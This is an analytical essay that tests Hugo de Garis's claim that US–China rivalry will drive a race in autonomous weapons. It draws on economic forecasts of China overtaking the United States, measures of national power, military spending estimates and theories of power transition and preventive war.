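# US–China power shifts and military AI: will rivalry drive a race in autonomous weapons?

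## What is the claim, and what has to be true for it to hold?

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and military budgets, and both are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, above all into uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats. Scholars of international relations and AI governance disagree about whether rivalry between the two states will turn this work into an arms race. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis bluntly argued early on that it will, in five sentences on "military momentum" in *The Artilect War* (2008). He wrote that China will overtake the United States as the century's dominant power, and that political rivalry will keep growing because Americans despise China for being a brutal one-party dictatorship. He argued that neither defence ministry can "afford to allow the other to get ahead" in designing intelligent soldier robots, so both will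 become firmly committed to building ever more intelligent machines.

De Garis, an Australian who had moved from theoretical physics to AI, was then running a brain-building project at Xiamen University in south-eastern China. In the 1990s, at a laboratory in Japan, he had set out to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001, but the laboratory closed in February of that year. The Xiamen plan was smaller. *The China-Brain Project* (De Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) described a four-year effort with a budget of 10.5 million yuan, about 1.5 million dollars at the time. The team planned to evolve 10,000 to 50,000 small neural networks one by one on special hardware, then join them into a brain to control the hundreds of behaviours of a two-legged robot. De Garis was enthusiastic about China's prospects in AI. In *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009), his friend and collaborator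 Ben Goertzel wrote that he had spent four weeks in China partly to look into "Hugo's stories" about those prospects. Goertzel came away thinking that the answer to almost any hard question about China is some form of "maybe" or "sort of".

The passage on robots belongs to a much larger argument. De Garis expected engineers to build artificial intellects, or "artilects", with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a person. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal up to 10 times a second, which makes 10¹⁶ operations a second. He estimated that a hand-held device storing one bit on every atom could reach 10⁴⁰. He conceded that speed alone is not intelligence and left the rest to neuroscience. He predicted that humanity would then split into "Cosmists", who would want the machines, "Terrans", who would oppose them for fear of extermination,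 and "Cyborgs", who would want to become such machines themselves. Late in the century the Terrans would strike first, and billions would die. He got that number by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars through 20 million in the First World War to between 50 and 100 million in the Second.

Military momentum is the last of the six arguments he lists for the Cosmist side, and he uses it to explain why nobody will be able to halt the work. Commercial interest in robots would make the industry hard to stop, and military interest would make it harder still. The great war he foresaw is not between the United States and China, whose rivalry only helps bring the machines into being. He also expected a global government by mid-century, which the Terrans would seize in a coup, but he did not explain how two hostile defence ministries would give way to one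 world state.

De Garis also offered no evidence for the link between rivalry and robots. His five sentences contain no growth forecast, military budget or example of a robot that either army was building, and the paper cites only his own 2005 book. Figures on military robots were available. P. W. Singer's *Robots at War*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that US forces in Iraq had 150 ground robots at the end of 2004 and 2,400 a year later, and gives a projection of up to 12,000 for the end of 2008. But soldiers wanted these robots mostly to deal with roadside bombs, and the insurgents planting the bombs had no robot programme to keep up with. So the steepest growth in military robots when de Garis was writing owed little or nothing to China.

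### The links in the argument

Without the artilects, the argument has four steps, any of which could be false even if the others are true: China overtakes the United States, this sharpens their rivalry, the rivalry makes both armed forces build the same machines, and the build-up is then hard to stop.

De Garis forecasts that China will overtake the United States, but he gives no date and doesn't say how to measure it. His "time frame" could stretch to the end of the century, which makes the forecast hard to refute. Forecasters now disagree about whether the overtaking will happen at all.

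His reasoning about rivalry is odd because he puts the overtaking first but attributes the hostility to China's form of government. If hostility comes from the dictatorship, a China that stayed poorer would be just as much of a rival, and a democratic China that grew richer might not be one. If it comes from the shift in power, the form of government matters less, and the danger should be greatest during a power transition, when a rising state catches up with the leading one and may pass it. He may have thought that the two causes work together, but a researcher would need different evidence to support each.

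Even a bitter rivalry would not necessarily lead both the US and China to build autonomous weapons. Commanders in each country would have to believe that such weapons could decide a war, or that going without them could lose one. They would also need some idea, right or wrong, of what the other side was building, and their industries would have to be capable of matching it. Either side could instead respond with something different, such as radio jammers, if that cost less than copying the weapons.

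A large weapons programme can continue after the original reason for it has faded, because it has budgets, factories and officers whose careers depend on it. This is probably the most plausible part of de Garis's argument. Yet governments do cancel weapons, and rivals have sometimes agreed to limits, so the difficulty of stopping must depend on the weapon and on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

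His next step, from soldier robots to Cosmism, is the weakest in the passage. A defence ministry that wants better robots wants machines that obey, and it has no obvious reason to want one that might exterminate its makers, which is the risk he attaches to artilects. He could reply that each side would reach artilects through a series of small improvements, none alarming on its own. Whether the United States and China will race to build autonomous weapons does not depend on this step.

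A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than any single link in it. If, purely for illustration, each of the four links had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. That figure is not the probability of an arms race, because a race can begin in other ways. It does not require one power to overtake the other. The Soviet economy never caught up with the American one, yet the two superpowers built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. A race may not even require much hostility if each government fears what the other could do with its weapons (the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe). Proof that China will never pass the United States would refute de Garis's version of the argument, but a race would still be just as possible.

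### Power, arms races and robots

Identifying the "dominant power" requires a measure of power, which here means a state's ability to get its way with other states, by force if necessary. Nobody can measure that directly in peacetime, so forecasters usually use gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, because governments pay for soldiers, laboratories and weapons out of that output. GDP is a rough substitute, since two countries with equal GDP may spend very different shares of it on arms, and one may also have allies or a fleet built up over fifty years. Market-rate GDP converts output into dollars at current exchange rates. Purchasing power parity (PPP) GDP values output at common prices, which raises China's figure because a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar buys in America. PPP is the better guide to what the Chinese government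 can afford in soldiers' pay and home-built drones, while the market rate is the better guide for imported machinery.

An arms race is a build-up by two rivals, faster than their normal pace, in which each arms because of the other. This motive is the hardest part to establish, since spending can also climb steeply on both sides when a technology gets cheaper, when manufacturers lobby well, or when a war elsewhere shows what a weapon can do. Two armies that buy similar drones after watching the same foreign war are not racing each other in this sense. Scholars use the term "action-reaction" for the pattern in which one side's programme responds to the other's. To find it, one has to ask whether the Americans would have bought fewer of these weapons if the Chinese had bought none, and whether the Chinese would have bought fewer if the Americans had bought none. De Garis's answer is yes in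 both cases, since in his account each ministry builds for fear of falling behind.

His phrase "soldier robot" also covers both military robots and autonomous weapons, which have to be distinguished to test the claim. A military robot is an uncrewed machine in the air, on land or at sea, whether a person steers it remotely or it steers itself. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. An armed drone is a military robot but not an autonomous weapon if a pilot watches through its camera and decides when to fire. That remains true if software flies the drone and marks likely targets, as long as a person must approve the attack. If the same drone searches an area and strikes whatever its software classes as a tank, it is an autonomous weapon, and the change may have taken only a software update that foreign observers could not see. Some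 autonomous weapons are decades old and look nothing like soldiers, such as ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once the crew has switched them on.

So a count of drones is only weak evidence about autonomy. The thousands of robots in Iraq were nearly all remotely controlled. An outsider could confirm that both countries were rapidly buying uncrewed aircraft and still not know whether they were competing to take people out of the decision to fire.

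### Who runs the military programmes

China's Ministry of National Defense has no command over troops, though De Garis wrote of the two countries' ministries of defence as if they were alike. Its staff deal with foreign armed forces, look after defence attachés and publish military news. Even in military diplomacy, the main office belongs to the Central Military Commission, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy* explains. The Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* calls the commission the country's top defence leadership and command centre. The commission is an organ of the Communist Party, and the force it commands, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also serves the party. The PLA dates from 1927, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2025), 22 years before the People's Republic was founded.

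In late 2026 China's Central Military Commission had only two members, President Xi Jinping, who also leads the party, and General Zhang Shengmin, who helps run the commission's discipline inspectorate. Xi had purged two of the country's top generals, according to ABC News's *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). A group this small could order a build-up, or call one off, faster than anyone in Washington could. It may also hear fewer professional opinions about whether autonomous weapons are worth the money. The later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* reports that some experts question what the turnover has done to the PLA's cohesion and readiness to fight.

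In the United States the president commands the forces through the defence secretary, whose department has also been called the Department of War since September 2025. The army, navy and air force run most weapons programmes, private companies build the weapons, and Congress has to authorise the programmes and vote the money. An American programme can therefore be stopped at points that have no Chinese equivalent. Members of Congress can also keep a programme going against the department's wishes to protect a factory in their district. If build-ups are hard to stop in both countries, the reasons probably differ.

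The US and Chinese militaries do plan against each other. Since 2021 the US defence department has called China its "pacing challenge", the opponent against which it measures its own forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese strategy focuses largely on a possible conflict with the United States over Taiwan, the self-governing island that the Chinese government claims. Its central concept, "active defense", is a set of ideas about how to fight a militarily superior adversary. This does not fit de Garis's order of events well. Chinese planners are preparing to fight the United States on the assumption that China is still the weaker side, so this part of the rivalry began without China first overtaking the United States.

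Relations at the top were warmer in late 2026 than his forecast of rivalries that "only heat up" would suggest. Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and a fourth meeting was due in December. The first two summits led to agreements to improve communication on AI risks and to extend a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control"; the Chinese state agency's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention weapons in that context. He also warned Trump over Taiwan. A US rule further restricting Chinese access to advanced AI chips took effect the same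 day, and analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three meetings. Officers from the two armed forces held talks in Washington and Shanghai in November, partly on how to avoid unsafe encounters at sea. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, denied that the United States was pursuing the "strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). That balance becomes harder to maintain as China grows, and Colby himself called its size and growth "extraordinary".

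## When, if ever, is China expected to overtake the United States?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose figures most forecasts start from, estimates that China's GDP overtook that of the United States around 2014 at purchasing power parity (PPP), a common way of adjusting for price differences between countries. IMF data put China's PPP lead at $11.7 trillion for 2026, according to Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026). At market exchange rates, the United States leads by almost as much. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports the IMF's October 2026 forecasts for the year as $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, or 66 per cent of the American figure.

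Lower prices in China account for the whole difference. Statisticians estimate the price gap from surveys, and their estimates change. The World Bank's price comparison for 2017 found the two economies almost exactly level that year, at about $19.6 trillion for China and $19.5 trillion for the United States. The date when China overtook the United States on this measure is therefore uncertain by about three years.

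In PPP terms, the open question is how long China will stay ahead. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published economic scenarios running to 2100. In *New OECD long-run scenarios*, its economist Yvan Guillemette writes that China remains the world's largest economy until the mid-2060s, when India passes it. This must be in PPP terms, since China has never been first at market rates, and it would mean a Chinese lead of about fifty years. The OECD designed the scenarios to study climate policy, and the India date comes from the one in which warming does a middling amount of damage. In that scenario, world growth slows from about 2.9 per cent a year to 1.3 per cent in the second half of the century, because workforces stop growing and poorer countries run out of easy ways to catch up.

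### The arithmetic of catching up

Most newspaper forecasts use market exchange rates, and a short formula reproduces them fairly well. If the American economy is R times the size of China's, and China's grows faster by g each year, the two are level after ln(R)/g years. In the IMF's 2026 figures, the American economy is $32.64 trillion and China's is $21.55 trillion, so R is 1.51. If China grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster, it needs 0.415/0.025, or about 17 years, and draws level around 2043. If it grows 1 point faster, it needs 42 years, and if both economies grow at the same rate, it never catches up.

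dpa-AFX's *IMF Raises Global Growth Outlook Despite Geopolitical Tensions* (2026) reports that the IMF expects China to grow by 4.5 per cent in 2026 and 4.0 per cent in 2027, and the United States by 2.3 per cent in both years. The growth gap would narrow from 2.2 percentage points to 1.7, and at those rates the time to parity would lengthen from 19 years to 24. One year's growth is a poor basis for a forecast of 2050, but the gap has been narrowing.

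These growth rates exclude inflation, but a comparison in dollars also depends on prices and the exchange rate. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026) gives the IMF's inflation forecasts for 2027 as 2.8 per cent in the United States and 1.4 per cent in China. Adding these to real growth gives 5.1 per cent for the American economy and 5.4 per cent for the Chinese one, a gap of only 0.3 percentage points. At that pace, and with a fixed exchange rate, China's economy would take almost 140 years to match America's. The inflation forecasts cover consumer prices, which are a rough stand-in for the prices of everything a country produces. Economists would usually expect the yuan to rise over time to make up for China's lower inflation, so that the dollar comparison would again reflect the gap in real growth. But nobody can say when that would happen,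 and the Chinese government manages the currency.

A stronger yuan can also narrow the gap in months by as much as growth does in years. If the yuan rose by 10 per cent against the dollar, China's output would be worth $23.7 trillion with no increase in production. With China growing 2.5 points faster than the United States, the wait would then fall from 17 years to 13. *ישראל נכנסה לראשונה ל־25 הכלכלות הגדולות בעולם* (Globes, 2026) reports that Israel entered the IMF's top 25 economies at market rates in 2026, partly because the shekel had strengthened, while ranking only 50th in PPP terms. Something similar seems to have helped China. The IMF's figure for its 2026 output is 11 per cent higher than the $19.4 trillion it had given for 2025, although real growth and inflation together come to only about 5.5 per cent. The rest must reflect a stronger yuan or revised data.

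The same effect worked against China earlier in the decade. Its share of world output at market rates fell from a record 18.5 per cent in 2021 to 16.6 per cent in 2025, according to Statistics Times' *China GDP* (2026). China's real growth was faster than America's over those years, but its share fell because prices rose quickly in the United States and hardly at all in China, and because the yuan weakened.

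### Forecasts at market rates

The most detailed recent forecast is the *World Economic League Table 2026* (2025) from the Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a London consultancy. It projects that China's economy will overtake that of the United States in 2045. In this forecast, China's output rises from 64 per cent of America's in 2025 to 74 per cent in 2030, 82 per cent in 2035 and 91 per cent in 2040, the last year in the published table. Some scholars of power transitions consider two states rough equals once the smaller economy reaches 80 per cent of the larger, which China would do in about 2034.

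Cebr's forecast also depends partly on prices and currency. It has China's output in dollars growing by 6.2 per cent a year between 2025 and 2040 and America's by 3.7 per cent, a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. Faster real growth accounts for about 2 of those points. The other half-point comes from what is in effect an assumption that Chinese prices, measured in dollars, will rise faster than American ones, though the opposite happened after 2021. Without that half-point, China would not overtake the United States until 2048 or 2049.

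A year earlier, Cebr had forecast that China would overtake the United States in 2057. It brought the date forward by twelve years because it had become more pessimistic about American growth, and it says that China's prospects had not materially improved. Cebr's *World Economic League Table* (2025), which summarises the same forecasts, adds that India will be the world's largest economy by the end of the century. On this forecast, China would therefore hold first place at market rates for a few decades at most. De Garis, by contrast, expected China to be the dominant power of the century.

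The investment bank Goldman Sachs uses a similar method over a longer period. Its economists project each country's workforce, investment and productivity, and assume that productivity in poorer countries moves towards the American level. They also assume that a country's currency rises as it gets richer. In the bank's first long-range study of the large emerging economies, in 2003, rising currencies accounted for about a third of the projected growth in their dollar output. *The Path to 2075* (2022), by Kevin Daly and Tadas Gedminas, projects that China's economy will overtake that of the United States around 2035, and that India's will also overtake it by 2075.

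Other forecasters expect a brief lead for China or none. Bloomberg Economics said in 2023 that China would narrowly overtake the United States in the mid-2040s and then fall behind again. The Japan Center for Economic Research forecast in 2022 that China would not overtake in the coming decades, citing its pandemic lockdowns, its shrinking workforce and American restrictions on technology exports. Capital Economics argued in 2021 that Chinese output would peak at somewhat under 90 per cent of America's around 2030 and then lose ground. The caption of Anadolu Agency's *World's largest economies* includes a projection by a group called BRICS+ Thinking that China will overtake by 2050. This projection deserves little weight because no method is given, and Cebr expects China to pass the projected output of $46.9 trillion by 2040 and still be in second place.

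### How well the forecasts have done

| Forecaster | Expected year of overtaking at market rates, with the year of the forecast in brackets |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | about 2040 (2003), 2027 (2007), about 2035 (2022) |
| Cebr | 2033 (2019), 2028 (2020), 2030 (2021), 2036 (2022), 2037 (2023), 2057 (2024), 2045 (2025) |
| Japan Center for Economic Research | before 2030 (2020), 2033 (2021), not in the coming decades (2022) |

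When de Garis was writing in 2008, Goldman Sachs had just started predicting that China's economy would overtake America's in 2027, earlier than it had previously forecast. A year before that date, the Chinese economy is still a third smaller, so the forecast has failed. But the bank's economists underestimated China in 2003, when they expected it to pass Japan around 2015. It did so in 2010.

The forecast dates have mostly followed the latest news. In December 2020, Cebr made its date five years earlier, after China's economy had grown in the first year of the pandemic and the American economy had shrunk. Two years later, after the lockdown of Shanghai and a sharp rise in the dollar, it pushed the date back to 2036. Little could have happened in those two years to change how fast either country would grow in the 2030s.

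Forecast dates are unstable partly because the formula divides by a small number, the gap between the two countries' growth rates. From the starting levels of the time, a constant gap of about 1.4 points a year produces Cebr's date of 2057, and a gap of about 2.3 points produces 2045. The two gaps differ by less than one point, and economists often miss next year's growth by that much. A forecast at market rates that reflected this uncertainty would range from the late 2030s to never, with 2045 as one value in that range.

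### What could change the growth gap

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued against extrapolating from past growth. Using data from many countries since 1950, they found that a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next. Spells of very rapid growth, above 6 per cent a year per person, typically lasted about nine years, after which growth fell almost to the world average of around 2 per cent. China's spell had already lasted more than thirty years, the longest on record. They thought state control, corruption and authoritarian rule made a sudden drop more likely, but did not claim it was inevitable.

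The figures behind Cebr's date imply that Chinese real output per person will grow by about 4.1 per cent a year until 2040, while the population shrinks by about a quarter of a per cent a year. If growth per person fell to the 2 per cent average, total output would rise by only about 1.75 per cent a year. The American economy grows by 1.9 per cent a year in the same table, so China would never catch up at market exchange rates unless the yuan rose substantially.

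China's record since 2014 only partly supports forecasts of a sharp slowdown. Growth has slowed but not collapsed. It officially averaged 6.7 per cent a year between 2015 and 2019, fluctuated during the pandemic and was 5.0 per cent in 2024. China also has more room to catch up than the world average suggests. Its output per person is about a third of America's in PPP terms, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all kept growing fast for many years after reaching that level. Unlike China today, though, they had growing workforces and were small enough to find foreign buyers for their exports without trouble.

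China's official growth figures may also be too high. Rhodium Group, a New York research firm, estimated that China's economy grew by between 2.4 and 2.8 per cent in 2024, against the official 5.0 per cent. The American economy grew by 2.8 per cent. If Rhodium is right, China is no longer growing faster than the United States, and the overtaking dates forecast from official data are not getting any nearer. The IMF and Cebr both use the official data.

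Demography is the easiest influence to predict, since most of the workers of 2045 have already been born. China's population has been falling since 2022. In the United Nations' middle projection (2024), it drops from 1.42 billion to about 1.2 billion by 2054 and 633 million by 2100, while immigration keeps the American population growing. In Cebr's table, the two trends together lower China's growth relative to America's by about 0.7 percentage points a year. China can soften this for a while by raising its low retirement age and moving more people from farms to cities. The decline is steeper after 2040 and is one reason several forecasters expect a Chinese lead to be short.

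Debt weighs on both countries, though in different ways. China borrowed heavily to build housing that it now has trouble selling, and property investment fell by more than 20 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Minfin's *Світова економіка перевищить $128 трлн* (2026). The economy still grew by 4.6 per cent in that period, helped by a 14.3 per cent rise in high-tech manufacturing. But households are spending cautiously, and China relies on exports to sell what they don't buy. ABC Color's *El FMI rebaja una décima, hasta el 4,5 %, su previsión* (2026) reports the IMF's finding that Chinese exports to the United States fell by 22 per cent between February 2025 and January 2026, and that sales redirected to other countries made up for 39 per cent of the trade exposed to American tariffs. Those countries may start to object to the redirected exports.

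In the United States the government itself borrows heavily. Cebr put American public debt at 125 per cent of GDP in 2025 and the annual deficit at 7.4 per cent, and warned that together they could cause financial markets to fall. It estimated China's deficit at 8.6 per cent. Both governments will find it harder to pay for pensions and weapons at the same time, and China will have to do so with a shrinking workforce.

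AI could change the growth gap more than any of these, and its effect is the hardest to forecast. Cebr's forecast of real growth up to 2040, 1.9 per cent a year for the United States and 3.9 per cent for China, includes no visible allowance for a jump in productivity in either country. If AI added one percentage point a year to American growth and nothing to China's, China would overtake the United States in the second half of the 2050s instead of 2045. If it added a point to both, the date would hardly change. If China gained more than the United States, because robots in its factories replaced the workers it is losing, the date would be earlier.

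The evidence so far is about investment and does not clearly favour either country. Spending on data centres and chips has supported American growth in 2025 and 2026. But the boom is under way in both countries, which together account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, according to the IMF's outlook, reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF's forecast assumes the boom will cool, and its economists list a fall in AI shares as a risk. A crash would probably hurt the United States more in the short run, because its growth relies more on this spending. If the investment pays off, the country with the most computing power should gain first, and in late 2026 that is still the United States.

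### Measures of power other than output

Scholars have built several measures of power meant to improve on GDP, but the measures differ from one another about as much as GDP at PPP differs from GDP at market rates.

| Measure | Year | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at market rates | 2026 | 66% |
| GDP in PPP terms | 2025 | about 134% |
| Composite Index of National Capability | since the mid-1990s | above 100% |
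| GDP times GDP per head, market rates | 2026 | about 11% |
| GDP times GDP per head, PPP | 2025 | about 44% |
| Lowy Asia Power Index | 2024 | 89% |
| Military spending (SIPRI) | 2024 | 31% |

The Composite Index of National Capability is the measure that researchers on war have used most. It averages a country's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and soldiers. The index rewards bulk, so China has led it since the mid-1990s, even though its economy was then less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates. China makes more than half of the world's steel, which alone adds about 0.09 to its score on a scale where the whole world adds up to 1. The index also put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, shortly before the Soviet collapse.

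Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, took this as a sign that the usual measures count resources but ignore what a country must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. In *The Power of Nations* (2018) he proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per head, so that a country scores highly only if it is both large and rich. He pointed to the nineteenth century, when China had a bigger economy than Britain but repeatedly lost wars to it. He found his measure somewhat better than GDP or the composite index at picking the winners of past wars and disputes.

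On this measure, GDP times GDP per head, China is far behind the United States. With Cebr's 2026 figures at market rates, the American score is about nine times China's. In PPP terms it is a little over twice China's. The measure equals GDP squared divided by population, and China has about four times as many people, so its economy would have to be about twice the size of America's (the square root of four) to match the American score. If Cebr's growth gap continued unchanged after 2045, China would reach that size in the 2070s.

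Beckley's measure has its own bias, because it treats people largely as a burden. A large population also supplies engineers, soldiers and a big home market, and a government can concentrate resources on its armed forces while most citizens remain poor, as the Soviet Union did. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head also has little theoretical basis. Using the square root of GDP per head, for example, would penalise China less.

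The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, publishes an Asia Power Index that measures only influence in Asia. It combines more than a hundred indicators under eight headings, including military capability, trade relationships, diplomacy and defence alliances. In the 2024 edition the United States scored 81.7 out of 100 and China 72.7. America's alliances account for much of its lead, and they would not disappear as soon as China's GDP overtook America's. They also do not grow with the American economy, and an American president could lose them much faster than China could build alliances of its own.

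Military spending is the measure most directly relevant to an arms race. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put 2024 military spending at $997 billion for the United States and an estimated $314 billion for China, whose official budget leaves out some items, such as part of its military research. SIPRI converts China's spending to dollars at market exchange rates, which understates how much that money buys, especially when it pays soldiers.

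Analysts who try to correct for this reach very different totals. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimated Chinese spending in 2022 at $711 billion, almost equal to that year's American budget. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024), by Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham, argues that such estimates count items twice and apply low Chinese prices to equipment that is not cheap in China. It puts Chinese spending at less than half of comparable American spending. The second estimate looks sounder, since pay is only part of a defence budget and jet engines and advanced chips cost China about as much as they cost other countries.

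China spends a much smaller share of its GDP on its armed forces than the United States does, about 1.7 per cent against 3.4 per cent on SIPRI's figures. If it had spent the American share in 2024, its military budget would have been about $630 billion at market rates. Matching the American total would have taken about 5.3 per cent of China's GDP, close to the share the United States spent at the end of the Cold War. That would be expensive for a country with an ageing population and a large deficit, but the Chinese government could decide to do it in any year, regardless of whether or when its economy overtakes the American one.

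## Do shifts in power lead to war or rearmament?

De Garis assumed that rivalry would sharpen as China overtook the United States. Political scientists have debated this since the 1950s. Power transition theory, the school closest to his view, holds that great powers are most likely to fight when a rising state draws level with the leading one. Other scholars see more danger in a leading state that fears decline, or in a rising state whose growth has stalled. Either China or the United States could therefore have the stronger motive to arm or attack, depending on who is right.

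### Which side has the motive to fight?

In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski described a pyramid of states. The dominant state at the top has made the rules of trade and diplomacy to suit itself and its allies. Industrialisation then makes other countries stronger at different speeds. A country that rises late did not help make the rules, and if it dislikes them it will try to change them once it is strong enough. Organski therefore thought war likely only if the challenger was both roughly equal to the leader and dissatisfied. On this account, the United States overtook Britain peacefully because it accepted most of the British order. Many earlier writers had instead believed that equality keeps the peace, since neither side can be sure of winning.

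Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output to compare the strongest states from the late nineteenth century to 1975. War broke out in five of the ten periods when one of these states was overtaking another, and in none of the other ten periods. Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that leading states weaken because the cost of defending their position grows faster than their income, while their technology spreads to rivals. A weakening leader can raise more money, cut its commitments or attack the rising state before it grows too strong.

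Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argued that the declining state is usually the one that attacks. A rising state gains from every year of peace, so it should wait, but a state that still has the strongest army and expects a deep and lasting decline has a reason to fight now. His best example is Germany in 1914, whose generals expected Russia to be too strong for them within a few years. Applied to the present, Copeland's theory suggests that the United States is more likely to start a war, while Organski's points to China.

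Neither theory fits every case. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought when the standard models predict they would wait. Copeland counts Nazi Germany as a declining power because it was losing ground to the Soviet Union. So the same country can count as rising or declining, depending on which rival a scholar compares it with.

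### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known count of power transitions is the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from a project by Graham Allison of Harvard. Allison coined the title phrase after the Greek historian's remark that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. The file lists sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of these rivalries ended in war. The exceptions are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, the American rise past Britain, the Cold War and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990.

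Twelve of Allison's sixteen cases ended in war, but that 75 per cent rate is a poor estimate of the risk between the United States and China. The cases are not a random sample, and even if they were, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 50 and 90 per cent. Hanania argues in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison defines his terms unclearly, leaves out other causes of war and chooses cases in a way that biases the result.

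The case file supports the complaint about definitions. In one entry for the early sixteenth century, France is the ruling power and the Habsburg dynasty is rising. In the next, which starts in the same period, the Habsburgs are the ruling power and the Ottoman Empire is rising. In another case, Sweden, with money from France, joined a war that others had been fighting in Germany for twelve years. The file also includes the wars between England and the Dutch Republic, although the Dutch still dominated at sea after them. Historians can also overlook rivalries that faded away more easily than those that ended in war.

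Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the exercise and found 21 cases instead of 16. They left three cases out of their estimate of the risk of war because those quarrels were mainly dynastic or religious, which makes them poor guides to the United States and China. The number of cases therefore depends on judgement.

Allison's count leaves out other causes of war, including alliances. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts his sixteen cases by whether alliances were involved, and finds war in nine of the ten with alliances and three of the six without. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence, but it is relevant to the United States, which has many Asian allies. The count also leaves out nuclear weapons. All twelve wars began before any state had them, and both of his rivalries since 1945 ended without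 war.

Statistical studies with more cases support a weaker version of the theory. Around 1990, Woosang Kim counted allies' strength in each side's total and found that great powers fought more often when the two sides were about equal, but that one side overtaking the other made little difference. Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner (1996) found parity most dangerous when the challenger was also building up its forces unusually fast, which they took as a sign of dissatisfaction. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson (2015) estimated how much each state's military strength was likely to change and found war more likely where they expected a large shift. China might look dangerous by that measure, because it has room to expand its armed forces quickly. But wars between great powers are so rare that all these studies rest on few events or draw on wars between much smaller states.

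### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War destroys things the winner could have kept, so two states should always be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains that they sometimes fail because states may bluff about their strength or, even when neither hides anything, because no higher authority can hold them to their promises. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that this second problem can lead to war when a large shift in power happens quickly. A rising state may sincerely want to promise restraint, but both sides know that nothing will hold it to that promise once it is dominant (*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Political Violence at a Glance). The declining state may therefore attack while its odds are still good.

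Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 per period to whoever holds it. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.4 from the next period on. War would reduce its payoff by 0.1 per period. It values each period at 0.9 of the one before, so receiving 1 per period for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a period, which is worth 6. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. After that, the rising state offers it only what it could get by fighting then, which is (0.4 − 0.1) × 10 = 3, or 2.7 after discounting. Peace is worth at most 3.7, so the declining state attacks.

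A permanent split, with 65 per cent of the prize for the declining state and 35 per cent for the rising state, would have left both better off than war. The declining state would get 6.5 instead of 6, and the rising state would get 3.5 instead of 2 if war costs it the same 0.1 a period. But the declining state can foresee that the rising state would demand 70 per cent once its odds of winning improved.

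| Assumptions | Value of fighting now | Best peaceful outcome | Declining state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall from 0.7 to 0.4 in one period; war costs 0.1 | 6 | 3.7 | War |
| Same fall spread evenly over ten periods; war costs 0.1 | 6 | 6.1 | Peace |
| Fall in one period; war costs 0.5 | 2 | 1 | War |
| Fall in one period; war costs 0.7 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. With a war cost of 0.1, the declining state keeps the peace if its chance of winning falls by no more than about four percentage points in a period. China's rise is far slower. Cebr forecasts that its share of the two countries' combined output at market rates will grow from 39 per cent in 2025 to about 48 per cent in 2040, or just under 0.6 points a year. Output is a crude guide to who would win a war over Taiwan, but the odds would have to move several times faster than output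 to give the United States a reason to attack in this example.

New weapons can shift the odds of winning a war faster than economic growth can. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, and that the danger of war is greatest when a rival cannot observe that investment. A state may then attack on ambiguous evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Autonomy is harder to observe than most military investments because a software update can add it. But it would give a rival a reason for war only if it improved a state's odds in battle far more than a few extra percentage points of GDP would.

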